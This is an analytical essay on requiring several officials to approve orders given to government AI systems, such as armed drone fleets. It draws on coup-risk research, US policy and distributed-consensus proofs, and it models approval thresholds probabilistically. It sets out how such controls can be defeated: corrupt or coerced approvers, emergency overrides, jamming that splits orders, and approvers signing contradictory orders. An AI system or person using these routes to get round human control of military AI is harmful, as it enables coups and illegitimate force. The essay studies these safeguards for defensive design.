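# Safety and Liveness in Quorum Authorization of Government AI Commands

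## What a command quorum is and the two ways it can fail

A command quorum is a rule under which a government AI system carries out certain orders only after several officials approve them. In its general form, the m-of-n quorum, an order takes effect only if at least m (the threshold) of n named approvers consent. Such rules have long been used in nuclear command and in the custody of cryptographic keys. Proposals to apply them to AI are recent, mostly not yet implemented, and chiefly concern military systems.

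For example, a country might have several thousand armed drones that steer themselves and pick targets within an objective that humans set. Their current objective is to patrol the northern coast. Changing it requires approval from any three of five officials: the defence minister, the chief of the defence staff, the commander of the drone force, the attorney general and the cabinet secretary. This is a 3-of-5 quorum.

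One night the minister, the chief of staff and the commander approve an order to surround parliament, and nobody asks the other two approvers. The three approvals are genuine, which is all the software checks, so the drones turn inland.

Now suppose nobody is plotting and an invasion fleet appears off the southern coast. A missile has killed the chief of staff. The commander can't be reached because the enemy is jamming the radio links at headquarters. The attorney general, who is quarreling with the government, has stopped answering calls. The minister and the cabinet secretary approve moving the drones south within a minute, but two approvals are short of the quorum, so the drones keep patrolling the north.

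The plotters in the first story are corrupt approvers. The term also covers officials who are coerced or impersonated, so a thief with three stolen keys counts as three corrupt approvers. A corrupt approver can wrongly approve an order, wrongly refuse one, or approve two contradictory orders. The missing officials in the second story are unavailable approvers, who may be dead, unreachable, too slow or deliberately absent. Refusal and silence both count as a missing approval.

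### The reasons for a quorum

Armies already contain a check of this sort, though nobody designed it as one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and that those people can refuse. Anyone planning a coup in an established democracy has to win over soldiers who are loyal to its institutions and who expect their comrades to be loyal too. A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse.

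Machines that obey one person would remove that check. Davidson and his co-authors expect militaries to be cautious about building such machines, but think it could still happen. Heads of state are often the formal heads of their armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to demand that the systems follow their commands. War, or the fear of it, could push a system into service before it is fully vetted. The obvious alternative, an AI that refuses illegal orders on its own judgment, is hard to specify. For example, it is unclear what the AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities disagree about what the law is.

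A quorum avoids part of that difficulty, because the software only has to count approvals while people judge whether a command is legal. But it provides much less protection than the soldiers' ability to refuse, which it replaces. An army has thousands of people, at every level, who might refuse, and a would-be dictator cannot know in advance which of them will. A quorum of five has only five people, all of whom can be identified and located.

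A command quorum also protects against only one path to a coup. In their table of candidate rules, Davidson and his co-authors match distributed control only to a flawed command structure. They treat hidden loyalties that a developer has trained into the system, the hacking of weapons already in service, and the secret construction of a private robot force as separate paths, each with its own remedies. Someone taking one of those paths would not need the quorum's approval.

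### The proposals

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar hold that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and they offer two ways to ensure this. The first keeps the existing chain of command. Lower-ranking officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general who wants to move a large force has to go through them. The second lets a large group of weapons act as one unit but requires several people to approve its orders before they take effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

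Only the 3-of-5 arrangement is an m-of-n quorum, and it would fail differently from divided command. Suppose twenty officers each command a twentieth of the drones, and three of them refuse an order or cannot be reached. The other seventeen groups still move. This helps a legitimate government under attack but is less good when the order is criminal, since Forethought's 2025 report notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Under the 3-of-5 quorum, all the drones move if at least three of the five approve, and otherwise none do.

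The proposal is a sketch and presents its recommendations as preliminary. It doesn't specify the number of approvers or the threshold, or discuss what the weapons should do when approvers cannot be reached. It does warn that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make them harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

The later Forethought article, from 2026, calls for more work on rules that would make it harder to turn autonomous weapons on domestic opposition. Its short list of examples includes "multi-party authorization schemes", geofencing (technical limits on where a weapon will operate), and a cap on how much autonomous force any one human can command. A note concedes that some of the proposed rules may slow the adoption of AI, and treats this as a serious drawback because protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives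 foreign competition. The author therefore prefers safeguards that do not significantly erode capability or adoption. Neither work estimates the separate harm of delaying or losing an urgent order once the system is in service.

### Whether anyone has adopted one

No government is publicly known to have applied an m-of-n rule to the orders it gives AI systems, though the United States has several rules that come close.

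The closest example is a control for ordinary computers called dual authorization, or two-person control. It appears in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency. An organisation picks certain privileged commands, and the system executes them only after two authorized people approve. NIST briefly touches on both of the failures above. It advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and to consider the risk of requiring dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The control is not specific to AI, though an agency could presumably apply it to an AI system's commands.

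The governing text for weapons is *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. According to the department, the directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and deployed, unless it meets specific exemptions. Several officials must therefore review the weapon, but they do not have to review each order that someone later gives it.

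Whether even one person must be able to exercise judgment over the use of force is in dispute. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June would instead put that phrase into law and require human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). None of the requirements the association lists sets a number of approvers.

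Presidential policy leans towards a single line of authority. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), its aims include controllable systems and clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. A quorum that could block the president would be hard to reconcile with that chain of command. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, and no new text seems to have appeared by early December.

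The Pentagon is bringing its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial operation by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones that include nominating a commander and talking with Congress about the command's powers, but it lists no procedure for approving orders.

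Developers' public fight with the Pentagon in 2026 was over what their models may do, not how many officials must ask for it. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI, Human Rights Watch reports, accepted "any lawful use". A developer could in principle write a quorum into its contract. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, NSPM-11 requires agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and a quorum clause might well count as a limit. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, includes a voting body inside the company that reviews government uses but cannot approve or block a contract. Its influence comes from disclosure, through an annual report that shows employees how often the chief executive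 overrode its findings.

Much military procedure is secret, so a lack of public information is weak evidence about it. The question remains open for classified American rules and for other governments.

### Safety and liveness

The two failures are violations of safety and liveness, two kinds of program property that Leslie Lamport distinguished in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. At a road junction, safety means that two crossing streets never have a green light at the same time, and liveness means that every driver eventually gets a green light. A junction stuck on red in all directions is safe but fails liveness because no driver ever gets a green light.

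For a command quorum, safety means that no order runs without legitimate approval, and liveness means that a legitimate order can be approved in time to matter. Either is easy to achieve without the other. An AI system that accepts no orders has complete safety, and one that obeys the first person to give an order has excellent liveness. Software can verify that three approvals are genuine but not that the approvers are acting lawfully, so an order can satisfy the quorum rule without being legitimate, as the order to surround parliament did.

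Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined liveness exactly in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A safety property fails at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A liveness property has no such moment because the required event may still happen, just as a light that has been red for an hour may yet turn green. Command doesn't fit this definition perfectly, because orders often have deadlines. Permission to move south is worthless once the fleet has landed, and a requirement with a deadline fails at a definite moment, which strictly makes it a safety property. The everyday usage, which treats a missed deadline as a liveness failure, is still more useful for quorums because it separates failures caused by too many bad approvals from those caused by too few good ones.

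### Counting the five

A blocking group is the smallest set of approvers whose absence or refusal stops an order. Its size is n − m + 1, where n is the number of approvers and m is the threshold. With five approvers and a threshold of three, that gives 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so three missing officials were enough to keep the drones in the north, but two would not have been. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold for the same five officials.

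| Threshold (m of 5) | Corrupt approvers needed to issue an order | Blocking group | Absences the quorum survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third columns always add up to six, or n + 1 in general, so raising the threshold by one means a conspiracy needs one more person and obstruction needs one fewer. The only way to raise both numbers is to appoint more approvers. In a 4-of-7 quorum, for example, it takes four people to issue a command and four to block one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely each extra official is to be corrupt or unreachable, and on whether one event could make several of them unavailable at once.

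Approvals can be missing for unrelated reasons. A dead official, a jammed headquarters and a traitor who refuses to sign together form a blocking group of three. A single corrupt approver can also make two contradictory orders valid. Suppose the minister and the chief of staff approve sending the drones south, the attorney general and the cabinet secretary approve keeping them north, and the commander signs both orders. Each order then has three approvals, so the software accepts both. A proof can establish how high the threshold must be to rule this out.

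The effective threshold of a quorum may also be lower than the one in the rulebook. It is the lowest number of people who can bring about an act by any permitted route, including fallbacks and emergency rules. If the defence minister may act alone whenever the other four fail to answer within ten minutes, the effective threshold of the 3-of-5 quorum drops to one, because the minister need only keep the others from answering. If any two approvers can appoint replacements for the rest, the effective threshold is two. Such routes exist for good reasons. The NIST catalogue that offers dual authorization also offers an audited override of access controls, for cases such as a threat to human life. But if one person can use that override on commands covered by the two-person rule, the rule's effective threshold is one, although the audit will record who bypassed it.

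The default action is what the AI system does when no quorum can be formed. It can hold, continue the last order, or shut down. For the drones, holding means circling where they are until the fuel runs low, continuing means patrolling the north while the fleet lands in the south, and shutting down means leaving both coasts unguarded. An enemy who can block the quorum can trigger whichever default the designers chose and plan around it.

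The choice of default also matters domestically. If drones already surround parliament and the default is to continue the last order, the plotters need no further approvals to keep them there. They already have the three people needed to block a recall by withholding approval. Davidson and his co-authors also suggest a remote, hard-coded off-switch under human control, which would provide another way to stop the drones as long as using it does not require the same three approvals.

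## What has been proved about thresholds

Computer scientists have proved exact limits on threshold rules, mostly for groups of servers that must keep identical records even when some fail. The proofs deal with two problems that people often confuse, authorization and agreement. A threshold high enough for authorization can be too low for agreement.

Authorization means that no order takes effect without enough approvals. Agreement means that two contradictory orders never both take effect. Under the 3-of-5 rule, authorization holds against two corrupt approvers, because they cannot issue an order by themselves. One corrupt approver can break agreement, as the commander did by signing both the order to go south and the order to stay north.

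### Authorization

The count for the five officials applies to a group of any size. An m-of-n rule is safe with up to m − 1 corrupt approvers and live with up to n − m absent ones. These two tolerances sum to (m − 1) + (n − m) = n − 1, whatever the threshold.

Suppose a government wants to tolerate f faults of either kind. Safety requires m − 1 ≥ f, so the threshold m must be at least f + 1. Liveness requires n − m ≥ f, so the number of approvers n must exceed the threshold by at least f. Together these give n ≥ 2f + 1. Tolerating two faults takes five officials and a threshold of three, and tolerating three takes seven and a threshold of four.

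This is just counting, and it holds however slowly messages travel.

### Agreement

A government must be able to change its orders, so "attack" on Monday and "hold" on Tuesday contradict each other only if both are accepted as the current order. One way to make this precise is to number the orders. Two orders then contradict each other if they have the same number but different content, and an honest approver signs only one order per number.

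Suppose two versions of order 12 each collect m signatures. That makes 2m signatures, but n people signing once each could supply at most n, so at least 2m − n people must have signed both versions. This overlap is called quorum intersection. Honest approvers sign only one version, so everyone in the overlap is corrupt. The two versions therefore cannot both pass if at most 2m − n − 1 approvers are corrupt.

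The rule still survives n − m absences. To survive f faults of either kind, it therefore needs a threshold of at most n − f, and safety requires 2m − n − 1 ≥ f. Putting the highest permitted threshold into the safety condition gives 2(n − f) − n − 1 ≥ f, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 approvers, the threshold is 2f + 1. Surviving one fault takes four officials and a threshold of three, and surviving two takes seven officials and a threshold of five.

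The table works this out for seven approvers.

| Threshold (m of 7) | Corrupt approvers tolerated in authorization | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Corrupt approvers tolerated in agreement | Absences tolerated in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

A bare majority of seven looks robust in authorization but tolerates no corrupt approver in agreement. Each step up in the threshold adds one signature to both competing quorums, so their overlap grows by two while the rule tolerates one fewer absence. Raising the threshold therefore gives more protection per lost absence in agreement than in authorization. The 6-of-7 rule stops four corrupt approvers from passing contradictory orders, but any two of them can block every order by refusing to sign.

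The counting argument covers only simple votes, but a procedure with more rounds of messages can't manage with fewer people either if an enemy can delay messages for an unknown length of time. Roughgarden (2021) gives a proof with three people in *Foundations of Blockchains*, and it carries over to officials. Alice and Carol are honest, and Bob is corrupt. Alice favours attacking and Carol favours holding. Bob tells each of them that he agrees with her, while the enemy delays all messages between the two women.

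Alice hears only from Bob. She cannot wait forever for Carol, who might be the faulty one, because the procedure is supposed to work despite one fault. As far as Alice can tell, both honest people want to attack, so she must eventually settle on attacking. Carol settles on holding for the same reason. Three people therefore cannot reliably agree if one of them may be corrupt, and the minimum is four, matching the formula.

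### When a command system needs agreement

Some command systems need only authorization. If a quorum only ever releases a single irreversible act, such as firing one particular missile, there is no opposite order to pass, because withholding approval already means "don't fire".

Agreement matters when machines carry out both "attack" and "hold" orders and different machines may receive different orders. A drone that has received both can follow a tie-breaking rule, for example that "hold" wins. If jamming blocks the "hold" message, the rule doesn't help, because the drone has received only "attack".

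How much damage a contradiction does depends on the system. *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007) compares three cases in which an attacker has split a group of servers into camps with different records. On a campus with electronic door locks, someone might keep access to a room for a few hours after losing the right to it. At a bank, a customer with $1,000 could withdraw it once at each of two branches. On a railway, each camp would control half the signals and have records of half the trains, which could easily cause a collision. Armed drones most resemble the railway case, since having half a force attack while the other half holds could be worse than carrying out either order in full.

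A government could instead have one office number all orders, with instructions never to issue a number twice. This avoids the larger quorum, but that office can then stop all orders by itself, and a corrupt office can certify two orders under one number.

### Telling a slow approver from a dead one

Even with honest approvers, a vote can get stuck. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three officials might sign "attack" and three sign "hold". Neither order can then reach five, even if the seventh official signs, so the officials need some way to vote again.

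Voting again is harder. Say four have signed "attack", two have signed "hold", and the seventh is silent. The seventh may have signed "attack" just before losing contact, in which case some drones already have a valid order to attack. If the other six then switch to "hold", other drones will receive a valid order that contradicts it. If the six wait to hear from the seventh, they may wait forever. The safe choice is for the two who signed "hold" to sign "attack", because that is the only order that could already have passed. Agreement protocols for servers rely on a similar step, in which a new round carries forward any choice that an earlier round may have completed.

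Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no procedure with fixed rules can guarantee a decision if even one participant may stop without warning. The result holds even if no participant lies and the network delivers every message exactly once. In their model, nobody knows how long delivery takes and there are no shared clocks or time-outs, so a participant who has stopped looks the same as one who is very slow.

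The proof starts with a row of starting positions. In the first everyone favours "hold", in the last everyone favours "attack", and each differs from its neighbour in one person's preference. The outcome must therefore change between two neighbouring positions. If the person whose preference differs between those two dies before sending anything, the others cannot tell the positions apart and must decide the same way in both. So in at least one of them the starting preferences do not settle the outcome, which still depends on who fails or whose messages come late. The longer part of the proof shows that, from any state in which the outcome is open, some order of delivery gets the next message through and leaves the outcome open. Repeating this forever produces a case in which nobody ever decides, even though every message arrives and nobody dies.

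Fischer and colleagues warn that their result does not make agreement impossible in practice. They conclude that the theory needs more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker requirements, such as requiring a decision only with probability 1.

The result also does not affect pure authorization, because counting signatures does not depend on why one is missing. But the reason matters once a rule lets someone replace a dead approver, because any time-out will sometimes class a slow official as dead. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), point out that if the assumed maximum delay is too short, a protocol may soon treat every participant as faulty.

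Most later work assumes partial synchrony, the solution proposed by Dwork and colleagues. Messages may take any length of time at first, but after some moment that nobody knows in advance, the global stabilization time, every message arrives within a known limit. Under this assumption, a protocol can be safe at all times and live after the stabilization time. Dwork and colleagues proved that this takes 3f + 1 participants if f of them may lie, and 2f + 1 if the faulty ones can only stop. The smaller number is the same as in authorization, but for a different reason. Here nobody signs twice, so an overlap of one person between quorums is enough to prevent a contradiction.

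For a military command, liveness once the network has settled may come too late, because none of these theorems contains a deadline set by an enemy. (The related CAP theorem, about networks that split in two, belongs with the evidence on jamming.)

The trade-off between safety and liveness is less strict if messages always arrive within a known time. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) gives the limits for both cases. Under partial synchrony, the fraction of corrupt members that safety can tolerate plus twice the fraction that liveness can tolerate is at most 1. When the maximum delay is known, the sum of the two fractions is at most 1, so the limit for agreement is no stricter than the limit for authorization. A 4-of-7 quorum, which tolerates no corrupt approver in the table above, could then tolerate three.

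The improvement comes from waiting. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) describes a protocol in which a user accepts a decision only after enough servers report that no conflicting proposal reached them for twice the assumed maximum network delay. An enemy who can slow the network beyond that assumed maximum can make contradictory orders pass, so under this kind of rule, jamming threatens safety as well as liveness. Governments that expect jamming should probably plan around the stricter limit.

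The limits also depend on whether the machines receiving orders can communicate with each other. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) works out the limits for sixteen combinations of assumptions. In one attack, corrupt members invent two complete, plausible histories and show a different one to each recipient, which works only if the recipients can't compare what they received. If recipients pass on what they hear and delays are bounded, a protocol can stay safe with up to 99 percent of members corrupt and live with up to 49 percent, provided the members themselves are always online. Under partial synchrony, communication between recipients doesn't change the limits. Drones that relay orders to one another could therefore catch a contradiction on a good network, but they shouldn't be relied on to do so under jamming. Safety here means only that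 every drone sees the same orders, so if 99 percent of approvers are corrupt, they can still issue a criminal order to all the drones.

### Tilting the balance

Most protocols for servers choose a threshold at which safety and liveness survive the same number of faults. Several groups have studied other thresholds. *Large-Scale Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Kouznetsov, Bhattacharjee and Rodrigues, 2007) suggests planning for failures that are usually few but occasionally numerous, as when attackers exploit the same bug everywhere. With ten servers and a threshold of nine, the paper's system stays consistent even if seven servers are corrupt, but it stops if two are missing.

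Li and Mazières studied what a system can still guarantee when more than f of its 3f + 1 servers are corrupt. With a threshold of 2f + 1, that many corrupt servers can create contradictory records. But as long as no more than 2f are corrupt, every quorum still includes at least one honest server, which will reject a request that no user made. This range, from f + 1 to 2f, is the gap between the table's two columns for corrupt approvers. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three or four corrupt officials could pass contradictory orders, but each order would still need at least one honest signature.

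The BFT2F protocol also makes each request carry a digest of the history its sender has seen, so a user who has followed one version of events can cross into the other at most once. This protection raised the time for an empty request from about 1.0 to 2.2 milliseconds, mainly because of longer messages and slower signatures. The added delay is negligible compared with the time a minister needs to read an order.

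Malkhi and colleagues define "alive-but-corrupt" members, who will break safety if they can but otherwise keep the system running because they profit from it. These members threaten safety but not liveness, so a system can tolerate more of them than fully malicious members. One configuration tolerates 10 percent fully malicious members plus 50 percent alive-but-corrupt ones.

Some plotters fit this description. Officials planning a coup want the drones to work and may approve routine orders to avoid suspicion, while an agent of the invading country would be happy to see the drones stuck. The assumption becomes less reliable once the coup begins, because plotters whose drones surround parliament have a strong reason to block a recall.

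The same protocol lets each user choose how many votes to require before acting. A user might require more votes for a $1 million payment than for a $5 one, since more members may be willing to collude over the larger sum. This resembles the proposal that larger changes in military objectives should need more approvers. However, a user who assumes too few corrupt members may have to reverse a decision later, which a government cannot do after an airstrike.

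In this design, the servers' threshold still limited how safe a cautious user could be. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) removed that limit. The paper's rule adds a round of voting in which a server locks onto a record and never votes for anything inconsistent with it. If liveness survives a fraction tL of corrupt members and safety survives a fraction tS, the best possible trade-off is 2tL + tS ≤ 1. Under this rule, one user can choose to have both fractions at about a third, while another user of the same system requires unanimity and is safe unless every member is corrupt.

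Neu and colleagues then measured how much high thresholds slow confirmation in practice, using about four and a half months of records from Ethereum, a large public blockchain whose members vote on each batch of transactions. With a 99 percent threshold, 95 percent of batches were confirmed within 30 minutes, a wait 60 percent longer than under Ethereum's standard rule. Much of the increase came from the extra round of voting. Raising the threshold from 80 to 99 percent lengthened the wait by only 25 percent, while the share of corrupt members the system could tolerate without losing safety rose from 60 to 98 percent.

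Higher thresholds meant longer waits during an outage. On 12 May 2023, at about 17:20, a software bug took many members offline and confirmations stopped. Users with a 67 percent threshold could confirm transactions again at about 18:30, while those with a 99 percent threshold had to wait until about 20:50. During a planned upgrade the month before, participation never fell below 90 percent, and users with thresholds up to that level saw no pause.

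These times are for computers, so the figures in minutes don't apply to a cabinet, but the pattern may well apply. A very high threshold does little harm while nearly everyone is present, but a lot when one event removes many members at once. A government would be most likely to face such an event in a war, when it would also most need the quorum.

Recent papers show that faster agreement requires more members or tolerates fewer corrupt ones. *Optimality and Trade-offs in Fast BFT SMR* (2026) proves that the fastest kind of agreement requires at least 5f + 1 members, instead of 3f + 1, to tolerate f corrupt ones. *Orcaella* (2026) counts c crashed members separately, and its fast route needs 5f + 3c + 1. With one of each, that is nine members and a threshold of seven. Without the fast route, the overlap argument above gives 3f + 2c + 1, or six members and a threshold of four. When members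 come and go unpredictably, *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (2025) finds that the quickest broadcast tolerates about 38 percent corrupt members, and a slightly slower one tolerates up to half. These designs save a round of messages, which could be worth three more officials if a person must read and sign something in every round, but is hardly worth it if software handles the rounds.

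Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden study what can be done after safety has failed. Two contradictory orders with valid signatures prove the guilt of everyone who signed both, which under a 5-of-7 rule is at least three people. Their procedure uses this evidence to expel the guilty and restore a single record. It does not rely on an outside administrator, since during an attack there may be nobody whom all sides regard as legitimate. If messages around the time of the attack arrive within some known limit, which can be long, an attacker with less than five-ninths of the members can cause at most one contradiction. The procedure also cancels recent decisions, which works for payments, but for a command quorum the useful part is the list of guilty members.

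### Officials are not servers

All these proofs assume a maximum number of corrupt and missing members. They show what a threshold guarantees if that assumption is true, but give no evidence that it is. Kouznetsov and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that two-thirds of servers are sound when hardware fails independently, but questionable when the danger is a bug or an attack. The assumption may be weaker for officials than for servers, because officials can share a building, a telephone network, a party, or a president who can dismiss them all.

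The approvers are also few. In a group of seven, each person is 14 percent of the group, so a 99 percent threshold requires unanimity. Small groups are awkward to repair too. Mazières (2019) notes in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network* that a closed group that has stopped reaching decisions cannot easily decide to change its own membership. A rule that lets the quorum vote to replace dead approvers therefore fails once too many have died, which is when the government needs it.

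Officials are also not interchangeable. Mazières compares this to American banking, where thousands of banks can fail one at a time without stopping the system, but losing the Federal Reserve's payment network would halt it. A simple count gives equal weight to the attorney general and the commander of the drone force, even if the commander also controls the radios the others use. Some research reviewed by Neu and colleagues replaces the count with a list of groups that might fail together. For a government, one such group might be the defence minister and everyone the minister appointed. The rule would then require any two quorums to share at least one person outside that group.

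Persuasion is harder to model. Malkhi and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses which servers to corrupt before the protocol starts, but an official can change sides halfway through a crisis, or stay loyal and sign a terrible order because of a forged intelligence report. If the same report convinces all seven approvers, no threshold will block the order. Persuasion can also protect the government, since a good lawyer among the approvers may talk the rest out of a crime.

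The main difference is that officials judge the merits of an order, while a working server votes for any valid request. The proofs therefore assume that every honest member is willing to approve. But an honest official may refuse, and a quorum exists partly so that someone will refuse a bad order. Each refusal counts as one of the n − m absences the rule can tolerate. Under a 5-of-7 rule, if one official is dead and another is cut off, all five who remain must think the order is right. The formula therefore overstates how many losses the quorum can survive when an order is controversial.

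The same problem affects resolving a split vote. A server will endorse either "attack" or "hold" for the sake of consistency, but an attorney general who believes that the attack is illegal may refuse to sign it even though it might already have passed. Software on each official's signing device could help by rejecting a second signature under the same order number, which would stop an honest official from contradicting an earlier order by mistake. But the guarantee would then depend on the security of the devices.

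## Probability models for choosing how many approvers

Proofs about quorums guarantee safety and liveness if faults stay within a limit, but they don't give the probability that faults will stay within it. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue that every such guarantee is a probability, because any number of servers can fail at once. One popular protocol for three servers is meant to be safe and live if at most one crashes. If each server has a 1 percent chance of crashing, the protocol has a 99.97 percent chance of being both safe and live.

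The same calculation works for officials. It requires the chance that an approver is corrupt, the chance that one is unavailable, and the harm from a wrongful order relative to the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Nobody has established values for these, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

### Five independent approvers

Call the chance of corruption c and the chance of unavailability u. The simplest model gives every approver the same c and u and treats their faults as independent, so that finding out the defence minister is corrupt would not change the odds for the attorney general. The number of corrupt approvers then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly k corrupt approvers out of n is

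C(n, k) × c^k × (1 − c)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

A wrongful order is possible when at least m approvers are corrupt, so the probability of this is the sum of this expression over every k from m to n. The probability of a blocked order is the same sum with u in place of c, starting at n − m + 1, the fewest approvers who can block an order.

Suppose c is 0.05 and u is 0.10. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of exactly three corrupt approvers is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.00113. Four or five corrupt approvers add another 0.00003, for a total of 0.00116.

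| Threshold (m of 5) | Wrongful order possible | Rightful order blocked | Cost ratio needed to justify this threshold over the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.081 | 65 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.41 | 11,000 |

Requiring four approvals instead of three cuts the chance of a wrongful order from about 1 in 860 to 1 in 33,000. It also raises the chance of a blocked order from about 1 in 117 to 1 in 12.

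Both columns need some caution. Three corrupt approvers make a wrongful order possible, but they might work for different people and never cooperate. The blocked column counts only absences, although corrupt approvers can also refuse rightful orders and honest ones may refuse them too. If all corrupt approvers refused, each approval would be missing with probability 0.145, and the 3-of-5 rule would block 2.4 percent of rightful orders instead of 0.9 percent. Honest refusals would raise that figure further.

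### How much worse a wrongful order must be

The last column compares the two risks. Raising the threshold from three to four increases the chance of a blocked order by 0.0729 and reduces the chance of a wrongful one by 0.00113. The change is worthwhile only if a wrongful order is at least 0.0729 / 0.00113, or about 65, times as harmful as a blocked one.

Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived the general rule. The article is about systems such as relay circuits, whose components may fail to close or fail to open, but Sah notes that the same mathematics can describe a committee. In the notation used here, a threshold of m beats m − 1 if the cost ratio exceeds

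[u / (1 − c)]^n × [(1 − u)(1 − c) / (uc)]^(m − 1).

With c at 0.05 and u at 0.10, the second bracket equals 171, so each additional approval requires a cost ratio 171 times higher. The 3-of-5 rule is therefore the best choice for any ratio between 0.38 and 65. A designer needs only a rough estimate of how bad a wrongful order is, such as a ratio between 1 and 50, to choose this rule.

The answer changes if the system needs agreement as well as authorization. One corrupt approver can then defeat the 3-of-5 rule, and the chance of having at least one is 23 percent. Defeating a 4-of-5 rule takes at least three corrupt approvers, and the chance of having that many is 0.12 percent. The fourth approval is then worth requiring even if a contradiction does only a third as much harm as a blocked order.

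Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern in servers. With a 1 percent failure rate, adding a fifth server to a group of four and raising the threshold from three to four makes the system 42 to 60 times safer, while the chance of stalling rises by a factor of only 1.67. Their proofs-based benchmark doesn't show this benefit because the four-server and five-server systems both tolerate one corrupt server.

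### Periods and requests

The table gives the probability of corruption over a period, such as a four-year term, but the probability of blockage on a single request. The ratio of 65 assumes exactly one urgent request per period. If a government makes ten, the stricter rule could block any of them, and the ratio needed to justify that rule rises to about 650. If there is only a one-in-twenty chance of a single urgent request during the term, the ratio falls to about 3.

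The NIST report *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) distinguishes reliability from availability. Reliability is the probability of not failing a security goal, which suits irreversible losses such as a leaked key. Availability is the proportion of time for which a goal is met. Reliability is therefore the right measure for a coup, while availability suits a blocked order only if the government can wait and ask again.

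Shortening the period reduces the danger from stolen keys. Brandão and colleagues describe schemes that regularly replace all the shares of a key, which brings the number of compromised shares back to zero. Suppose thieves steal officials' keys at a steady rate, so that each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen per term. Replacing every key halfway through the term would cut the risk of a wrongful order under the 3-of-5 rule from 0.0012 to about 0.0003. Replacing keys would not stop an approver who has joined a plot, because that approver would receive a new key.

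### One event that takes several approvers

The model's weakest assumption is that approvers fail independently. One event can corrupt or remove several approvers at once, and such common-cause failures are well documented in computing. Frank and colleagues mention faults that cluster around software updates, as in the CrowdStrike outage, and vulnerabilities that expose every machine using the same type of security chip. Officials who share a building or a political party can also fail together.

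The model now includes two rare events. There is a 1 percent chance that a single faction controls three of the five approvers, and a 2 percent chance, on any urgent request, that one strike has removed all five.

| Threshold (m of 5) | Wrongful order possible, with the faction | Rightful order blocked, with the strike | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.37 |
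| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.100 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.42 | 330 |

The faction makes a wrongful order about ten times as likely under the 3-of-5 rule and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. It also strengthens the case for a fourth approval, which becomes worthwhile at a cost ratio of 7 instead of 65, because the faction would need an ally among the two officials it doesn't control. That benefit depends on the faction having three members. If it had four, the risk under the 4-of-5 rule would also be at least 1 percent.

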